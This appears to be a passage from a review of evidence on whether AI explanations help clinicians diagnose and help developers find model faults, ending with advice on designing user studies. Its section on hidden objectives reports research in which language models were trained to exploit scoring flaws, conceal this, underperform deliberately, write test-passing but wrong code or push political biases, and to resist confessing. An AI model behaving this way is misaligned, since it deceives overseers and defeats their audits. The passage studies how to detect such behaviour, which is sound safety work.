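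A more recent trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested annotations on head scans. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees each looked for bleeding in 50 scans. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction, or with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right for 80% of the scans.

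The main result in Yesil's summary is an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with correct, annotated AI advice compared with no AI. A clinician who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. This result doesn't support the title, because the comparison leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong and doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the answer they came with. The summary directly compares annotated and plain predictions only on how useful people found them, and people rated the annotated ones slightly higher.

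Clinicians in the trial also lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, reports the same result. Like the gain in the used-car experiment, this difference may partly reflect how often the AI was right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes of the first kind and three of the second.

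### Diagnoses and reasoning from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomly assigning 101 US radiologists to four groups. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and typed their answers instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The single diagnosis sometimes came with a very brief explanation, so it was not a perfect prediction-only baseline.

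| Shown to radiologists | Group size | Accuracy of the AI alone | Gain over the group without AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the chain of thought led to a significant gain over working alone. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (P = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 points (P = 0.004). The explanation may not account for all of this advantage, because asking GPT-4 for a different kind of answer also changed how often it was right. With the chain of thought, it correctly diagnosed one more case out of 20 than with the single diagnosis. Since radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, that extra case could account for up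 to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the chain of thought still did better. Second, they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the chain of thought had no significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

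Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the AI's mistakes. The figures in the last column support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a chain of thought as with a single diagnosis, so there is no sign that the reasoning helped them catch errors. The list may have done harm by making them think the right answer had to be on it, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest.

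GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. The model dates from 2023, and a newer one might make fewer and different mistakes, so the comparison between formats would need repeating.

### When the AI or the explanation is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would keep clinicians from being misled by a deliberately biased model. In a survey, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems, saw their chest X-rays and judged what was causing the illness. Some of the AI's predictions were based on irrelevant facts, such as a prediction of pneumonia because the patient was over 80. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps over the X-rays, which could have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong information.

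Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two losses was not significant. The explanations were heat maps, and a heat map that highlights something irrelevant warns clinicians only if they recognise that this is a sign of a problem.

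He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested the effect of adding an explanation to an AI's advice. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, so the study is about treatment rather than diagnosis. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. Their average difference from an expert panel's doses fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of 10. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from junior clinicians, while senior clinicians changed little.

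In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so the size and direction of the effect shown beside each factor no longer belonged to it. The explanations then helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for junior clinicians. This is evidence that clinicians responded to the content of the explanations, not just to their presence. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it could also have fallen because clinicians noticed something odd and sensibly became less confident. With only eight clinicians and ten cases, the result is suggestive at best.

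The explanations treated as correct in this experiment may not have shown how the model actually worked. Three specialists reviewed early versions, and the researchers then added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one case, the original explanation showed a particular combination of blood glucose and insulin as lowering the recommended dose, which made no medical sense. The revised explanation showed it as raising the dose, although the insulin model had not changed. If the model really was responding to that combination in the wrong way, the revision hid a fault that a doctor would have wanted to know about. Specialists rated 74.3% of the revised items fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they were judging whether the items agreed with medical knowledge, not whether they were faithful to the model.

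The timing of an explanation may also affect how doctors respond to it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. Requiring doctors to record a first diagnosis before they see the AI's output might reduce this reliance. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

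### Accuracy and time in sleep medicine

Explanations seem to have helped more in a study of sleep recordings, though they also slowed people down. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing conditions such as sleep apnoea. The professionals do this as part of their ordinary work, and each scored about twelve hours of recordings.

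Participants worked without AI, with its predictions alone, or with predictions and explanations. The explanations showed the AI's confidence over time, the threshold at which it reported an arousal, and the signals that contributed most to each prediction. Participants received the AI's help either from the start or only after doing their own scoring, as a check. When they used it as a check, adding explanations improved detection of individual arousals by about 30% compared with predictions alone.

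The researchers measured accuracy against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Sleep experts often disagree about arousals, so some of the improvement may come from people adopting the AI's standard rather than finding arousals that everyone would accept. The experiment also couldn't show which part of the explanation helped. Displaying the AI's confidence might have been enough, without explaining which signals mattered.

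Explanations and the extra checking step both made scoring take longer. Most participants preferred help from the start, which was faster, although explanations had improved accuracy when people used them for checking. Seven of the eight participants were willing to use the system with few or no changes. A sleep laboratory would have to decide whether better scoring was worth the extra time, especially if patients already wait a long time for results.

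### How strong the evidence is

For *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. In another 90 articles that they read in full, no health professionals had evaluated the explanations. The review of cancer imaging found the same gap.

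Ud Din and colleagues rated each study on five criteria suited to its design, then adjusted the rating for the number of clinicians. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, and any with 10 to 19 at moderate risk at best. Only eight of the 51 studies (15.7%) were at low risk. A study as small as the sleep experiment would be at high risk however carefully the researchers had run it. Ud Din and colleagues admit that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but a result from eight people can easily depend on one or two of them.

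The rule doesn't account for the number of cases. A hundred radiologists who read the same 20 cases provide good evidence about those cases, but much less about the thousands of others they might see. This matters particularly for errors, because GPT-4's chain of thought led to the wrong diagnosis in only four of Spitzer and colleagues' cases.

Ud Din and colleagues also found that the kind of explanation may matter. Several studies linked explanations that used similar examples or medical concepts to better decisions as well as better opinions of the AI. Feature attributions, including heat maps, more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. The melanoma system used both medical concepts and highlighted regions, so we can't tell from its results which helped. To find out, researchers would have to give different doctors different explanations of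 the same predictions.

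## Do explanations help developers and auditors find faults?

Fault-finding allows a stricter test of explanations than diagnosis does, because researchers can plant a defect in a model and so know exactly what people should find. They then compare how often people find it with and without an explanation tool. An explanation counts as useful only if it leads someone to the defect, however sensible it looks.

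Debugging is also the use to which critics object least, and even Afroogh and colleagues accept it.

### The horse classifier

In one success, heat maps exposed a fault in one of two image classifiers that both did well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made the maps with a method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. For pictures of horses, one classifier's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other's highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a small tag gave the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it appeared mainly on those pictures.

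The researchers then tested the classifiers directly. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the second classifier became much less sure that it was looking at a horse, while the first hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the second classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". This is strong evidence because the researchers used the heat map only to decide what to test, so the results don't depend on the map being faithful.

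The first classifier, a neural network, also had a fault. It partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories. They found it only after a program grouped the maps by similar patterns, and they confirmed it by changing the padding.

These cases show that heat maps can lead people to real faults that accuracy scores miss. They don't show how many other faults the maps missed, or whether someone could have found the tag as quickly by checking which pictures the classifier got wrong. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that such tools have revealed comparatively few previously unknown faults.

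### Data scientists with a faulty dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model that uses one curve for each input and adds up the results. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. They gave credit for any answer that showed confusion or suspicion.

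Even so, participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but they could have known that without a tool. Only four noticed a problem with age. The researchers had changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly that age. The display showed the jump, but one participant accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three different names.

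Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names on the displays so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these altered displays were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they weren't significantly more likely to express suspicions about it, and they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds of participants rated the model highly for readiness.

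People read the additive model's displays more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models. But the participant who accepted the jump at age 38 was using an interpretable model, so such a model doesn't guarantee that people will question what they see. The study shows that people misuse these tools, but neither part included a group without a tool, so we can't tell whether people would have found more or fewer faults without them.

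### Faults that users did not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, studied what heat maps show separately from how people use them. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. Heat maps from the methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP, gave weight to the background.

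They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend selling it. Everyone saw the classifier's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map. Across the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people said the faulty classifier's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

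The lower ratings suggest that the maps may have helped a little, but the researchers couldn't tell without a prediction-only baseline. They added one in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers and warned only some of the participants that a classifier might be using irrelevant signals. Besides heat maps, the study tested scores for how much a named concept, such as stripes, affected the output, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced the output.

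| Shown with the predictions | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings, and a useful explanation should lower them only for the faulty model. The paper concludes that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning, because these people never clearly rejected the faulty model. This is a strict standard, because all three explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With heat maps and concept scores, the sound model's median stayed at 4, so those two explanations seem to have made people less sure of the faulty model, though not enough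 to reject it. The training pictures lowered the ratings of both models, so they may just have made people more doubtful in general.

Only people who both received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. However, someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so a developer who has never thought of hospital tags won't ask how much they matter.

The same paper shows why heat maps can fail even when someone reads them carefully. The researchers trained networks to estimate the age of bones from X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to the X-rays of all the youngest patients. The maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had one, but they couldn't reveal it to a developer who looked only at X-rays without tags. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network didn't use it. Maps from sound networks scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the map that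 a tag-reliant network should produce, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated pictures score near 0. None of the heat map methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on a blurred background, which has no obvious shape.

### Planted triggers

A trigger is an input feature that makes a model give a particular wrong answer. Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Some were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label the photograph "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Others were visual styles, such as wood grain. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced the label "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

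One study first gave 16 heat map methods the easy task of explaining pictures that already contained a patch. A good map should highlight the patch, but most of the methods hardly did better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

They then tested nine methods that need no pictures containing the trigger. These methods generate or assemble images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the images will resemble the trigger. The researchers gave the images from each method to 100 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods.

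Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. Combining all nine methods gave the best result, though not by a significant margin. No method helped people identify the visual styles.

A developer looking for a real fault would have a harder task, without a list of eight possibilities that included the right one. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect on the network, so they may be easier to find than natural faults. However, the researchers used only 12 triggers and one kind of question, and they don't claim that a method that fails their test is worthless. These experiments are also several years old and used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models.

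### Whether SAEs do better than simpler methods

Much of the hope for finding faults in language models rests on examining their internal activity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that if SAEs reveal the concepts a model uses, they should help with a practical task. They chose probing, which means training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect something from a model's internal activity. A probe might detect whether a headline appeared on a front page or, more usefully for an auditor, whether the model is behaving deceptively.

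The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. To build an SAE probe, they trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. The alternatives were five standard methods, such as logistic regression, that used the model's activity without an SAE.

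The researchers imagined someone who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on practice data, and then uses it on new data. They calculated how well this person would do with and without SAE probes among the options. They didn't just compare the best SAE result with the best alternative because, with enough SAEs to choose from, one would probably win by luck. With plenty of data, the person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would be slightly worse than without SAE probes.

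SAEs might be more useful when data are poor, because poor data should have less effect on a probe that relies on a few meaningful features. The researchers tested this by reducing the number of training examples to as few as two, making one answer much rarer than the other, or giving up to half the examples a wrong label. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the new texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, ordinary logistic regression usually did better.

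SAE features have readable labels, which could help developers and auditors find out what a probe relies on. In a task about whether a sentence mentioned a living room, one of the probe's eight features was labeled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments", which is irrelevant to the task. Using only the most relevant feature made the probe somewhat better on unfamiliar texts. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to look for accidental patterns and bad labels in datasets, they got similar results with simple methods that didn't involve SAEs.

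SAEs may still be useful for other tasks, and probing may be an unfavourable test of them. To train a probe, someone has to know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it. SAEs might be more valuable when an auditor doesn't know what is wrong with a model.

### Hidden objectives and behaviours

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. This is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much interpretability tools helped. To measure that, researchers would have to compare teams that had the tools with equally skilled teams that had the same resources except for the tools. Four teams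 are too few for that comparison, and researchers can't repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer. In another 2025 exercise that *AuditBench* cites, investigators who could only send messages to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Auditors may therefore need more than conversation with a model to find some faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of another model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the copies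 not to confess. The combinations produced 56 models.

In every condition, the investigator could chat with the model and change the model's general instructions. In all but the baseline condition, it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the investigator listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

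| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words are fixed, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
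| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce unusual text that may reveal what it learned in training, but they don't provide explanations. A second language model writes a wide variety of prompts for these tools. The improvement comes from those prompts, because when the investigator had to write its own, it did no better than with chat alone.

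SAEs helped little with any type of model. For some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words, were among the most useful of these tools. But for models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse on average with tools that use internal activity than with chat alone. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points for the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had this stronger training.

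SAEs did help in one case, where a model was biased against AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it noticed active features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. But it succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and with two of the best prompting tools (15 runs).

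In another case, the SAE provided a good clue that the investigator failed to use. For the model that wrote programs to pass specific tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the programs really solved the problems. A better investigator might have checked, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect improved agents to make better use of such clues. The low score for SAEs therefore partly reflects the limits of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5.

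The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the researchers created them with narrow extra training that leaves clear traces inside a model. If so, tools that use the model's internal activity may have had an advantage in this test that they would not have in a real audit.

### When a doubtful lead is worth checking

Defenders of these tools can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be right to help someone find a fault. A developer can treat it as a lead and check it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. On this view, a tool only has to be right often enough to justify the time people spend checking its leads.

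This is a good reply, and it changes what researchers should measure. Suppose a fraction p of a tool's leads are right and each lead takes h hours to check, including the time needed to run the tool. A developer who follows the leads will find p/h faults per hour. If the same developer would find r faults per hour without the tool, the tool is worth using when

p/h > r.

For example, if one in ten of a tool's leads is right and each takes half an hour to check, a developer will find one fault every five hours on average. That saves time for someone who would otherwise need eight hours to find a fault, but not for someone who would need three. Faults also differ in importance, so a tool that finds fewer but more serious ones might be the better choice.

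Researchers therefore need to give people with and without the tool the same amount of time, then count the confirmed faults and the false leads, which take time away from better ideas. In AuditBench, the investigator found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with summaries from Petri. It questioned the model about a third as often when it had the summaries, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. But the investigator found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes more often with the summaries, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 without them. The attempt to make models more honest did worse, because many of them reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed up those reports.

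Sheshadri and colleagues come close to the right measurement because they gave every tool the same limit of 25,000 tokens. But the limit didn't include the tools' own output, so a lot of extra work done through the automatic prompts wasn't counted. The scoring also allowed nine wrong guesses for every right one. An auditor would have to investigate all ten before knowing which to believe.

The reply also covers only one of an auditor's jobs, finding faults. A tool that often misses faults can still help with that job if the ones it finds are real and easy to confirm. But an auditor may also have to decide whether a model is safe to use, and finding nothing with such a tool is weak evidence that it is. An auditor who looked only at heat maps of X-rays without hospital tags would have seen no sign that the model relied on the tags, and would have been wrong to approve it.

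## What a convincing test of an explanation requires

Hundreds of papers on explanation tools include user studies, but many of those studies could not have shown that an explanation helped. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 such papers and reported that most of the studies were hard to reproduce and lacked features such as a baseline, placebo explanations or a discussion of limitations. The participants and tasks also tended to have little in common with the tool's intended users and their work.

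Other reviews describe similar problems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of these used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reports that user studies often fail to evaluate the explanation itself.

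In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers published between 2012 and July 2022. In 194 of them (88%), the researchers gave no reason for the number of people they tested. Yet 150 papers drew conclusions about users or people in general, and 127 of those gave no reason for their sample size. Peters and Carman counted a paper as generalising if it made even one broad claim, however careful the rest was, so their count of 150 may be slightly too high.

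### A claim that a test could prove wrong

Suppose a company sells an AI that looks for tumours in chest scans, and claims its heat maps help radiologists reject the AI's wrong answers. To test this, researchers have to specify details such as which radiologists the claim covers, what they would see without the maps, and how large a benefit would matter. A testable version might be that hospital radiologists accept 40% of the AI's mistakes when they see only its answer, and that adding the heat map cuts this to 30% without making them reject many more correct answers.

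The researchers can then test whether the map matches the model by using a copy whose rule they know. They could train the copy on scans in which a small mark in the corner always accompanies a tumour, then add and remove the mark to confirm that the copy relies on it. A faithful map should highlight the mark for this copy but not for a model that doesn't use it. The researchers need to test both models because, in the earlier experiments with planted hospital tags, heat maps tended to highlight the tag even when the network didn't use it. A corner mark is an easy case, so they should also plant something less obvious, such as a slight change in lung texture.

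A map that fails this check might still help radiologists by drawing their attention to a tumour. The company could then sell it as a visual aid, but not as an account of the AI's reasons.

### Five groups of radiologists

To find out whether the map helps, the researchers could assign radiologists at random to five groups that read the same scans.

| Group | Shown with the scan | Possibility that the group tests |
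|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Radiologists do just as well alone |
| Prediction only | The AI's answer | The answer provides all the benefit |
| Confidence score | The answer and its probability | A single number works as well as a map |
| Placebo | The answer and a map made without the model | Any map works as well as the real one |
| Explanation | The answer and the real map | |

The placebo map has to look like a real one, for example by highlighting randomly chosen patches of lung of the usual size and shape. Without a placebo group, researchers may credit a map with effects unrelated to its content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps from LIME raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points (interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words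 raised it by about 7 (interval 3 to 10). Most of LIME's apparent benefit may therefore have come from highlighting any words at all, perhaps because people read the reviews more carefully.

Shymanski and colleagues argue that researchers should compare explanations with a better baseline than no explanation. A placebo is a useful addition to that baseline but should not replace it. If the placebo map misleads radiologists, a useless real map will look helpful by comparison, and researchers can detect this only if another group sees the AI's prediction without a map. The choice of comparison was one of the factors that *How explainable AI affects human performance* examined to explain why results varied so much across 68 studies of saliency maps. In those studies, explanations often had no effect and sometimes did harm.

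### Wrong answers, right answers and trust

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a radiologist has few chances to catch a mistake, so researchers usually add cases in which the AI is wrong. This is sensible, but it makes overall accuracy in the study a poor guide to accuracy in a hospital. Suppose a study of a task with two possible answers had the following results.

| | Prediction only | With the heat map |
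|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right on 50% of scans | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right on 90% of scans | 91.5% | 90.7% |

In the study, where the AI is wrong on half the scans, the map raises accuracy by 4 points. In a hospital where the AI is right on 90% of scans, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, because small losses on the many correct answers outweigh large gains on the few wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to report the first two rows separately and recalculate accuracy for the error rate expected in use. The recalculation assumes that radiologists would behave the same way with a more reliable AI. A missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan, so the study should count both.

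A questionnaire about trust can't replace these measurements. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. Trust may still be worth recording, since radiologists are unlikely to use a tool they dislike. But if trust rises and radiologists don't reject more of the wrong answers, the company's claim has failed.

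The researchers should also record how long radiologists spend on each scan. A radiologist who spends an extra 20 seconds on each of 60 scans a day loses 20 minutes, and might catch more mistakes by spending that time on the hardest scans.

### How many people a study needs

A study's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To compare the averages of two groups of equal size, they need roughly

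n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / d²

people in each group. Here d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For d = 0.3, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 = 174.2, so each group needs 175 people. The last column below shows the difference in accuracy if people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

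| Standardised difference | People per group | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10.8 points |
| 0.5 | 63 | 6.0 points |
| 0.3 | 175 | 3.6 points |
| 0.09 | 1,936 | 1.1 points |

The last row uses Haag's estimate of the average benefit of adding an explanation to an AI's answer. A study with 20 people per group, like two of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 or more, which is ten times Haag's estimate. Peters and Carman found that 111 of the 126 purely quantitative studies in their review reported no such calculation.

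Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true size, and the many studies without a significant result will seem to show that the tool doesn't work.

Five groups of 175 would require 875 radiologists, which is unrealistic. Researchers need far fewer if each radiologist reads some scans with the map and others without it, because they can compare each radiologist's two scores. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing two conditions takes about 88 radiologists in total instead of 350. Researchers have to randomize the order of the conditions and should show each radiologist different scans in each. Otherwise practice could account for the gain, as it could in the melanoma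 studies.

The company's claim concerns wrong answers, so the study also needs enough of those. To detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share that radiologists accept, each condition needs about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² = 353

responses to wrong answers. With ten wrong answers per person, 36 radiologists in each group would provide enough if every response were independent. But some radiologists are more cautious than others, so one person's responses tend to be alike. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the number to about 68. Adding more radiologists wouldn't make up for having too few different mistakes, because a map might expose those ten and miss the next ten.

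### Fixing the plan and repeating the test

Researchers who measure accuracy, time, confidence, trust and agreement have five chances to find an effect. If the explanation affects none of them and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers have more chances if they can decide afterwards whom to exclude. They can prevent much of this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main outcome, the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the planned analysis before they collect any data.

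In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins recalls that only 36% of results held up when the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies. He blames small samples, unpublished failures and flexible analysis, and says that preregistration and open data have since become common in psychology. But preregistration doesn't improve a bad design, such as one with no prediction-only group.

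A laboratory result also has to hold up in practice. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, note that tests with experts doing real tasks can give very different results from simplified tests. For example, researchers repeated an experiment on fraud in online shopping but changed the parts that were unlike the real job. They reached very different conclusions and found no evidence that the explanations they tested added anything.

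Such tests are slow, so it makes sense to run quicker ones first. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) proposes a series of studies like those in medicine, where success in a small study justifies a larger one. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes researchers who wanted to know whether highlighting relevant text would help conference organisers match papers with suitable reviewers. They started with a stand-in task and stand-in users.

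For the heat map, the last stage could be a trial in several hospitals, with the map available on randomly chosen working days. The trial would record missed tumours, unnecessary follow-ups and reading times. If the company replaced the AI, the new version would need at least a new faithfulness check and a smaller test with radiologists, because it would make different mistakes.

### The most that an explanation could add

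When a study finds no benefit, the explanation may be poor, or the task may have left little to improve. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the possible improvement before running the study. They start from a proof about an ideal reasoner, who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth and always makes the best decision it allows. A program computes the heat map from the scan and the AI's answer, so an ideal reasoner who already has both learns nothing from the map. If R is the best average score possible with the information in brackets, then

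R(scan, answer, map) = R(scan, answer).

Real radiologists overlook things and misjudge probabilities, so the map might help them get more out of the scan. But anyone who claims it does has to say which of these errors it helps prevent. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman says a new explanation method should come with a specific task and a model of how people will use the explanation to do that task better.

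The calculation is easy to follow with a simple example. Doctors have to decide whether to do a biopsy, and Guo and colleagues' scoring gives 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for not doing one. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Someone who knew only this would do no biopsies and average 0.5, since doing them all would average 0.4. Now suppose the scans divide the patients into two groups of 50, with disease in 70% of one and 10% of the other. An ideal reasoner would do biopsies only in the first group, for an average of

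(0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6.

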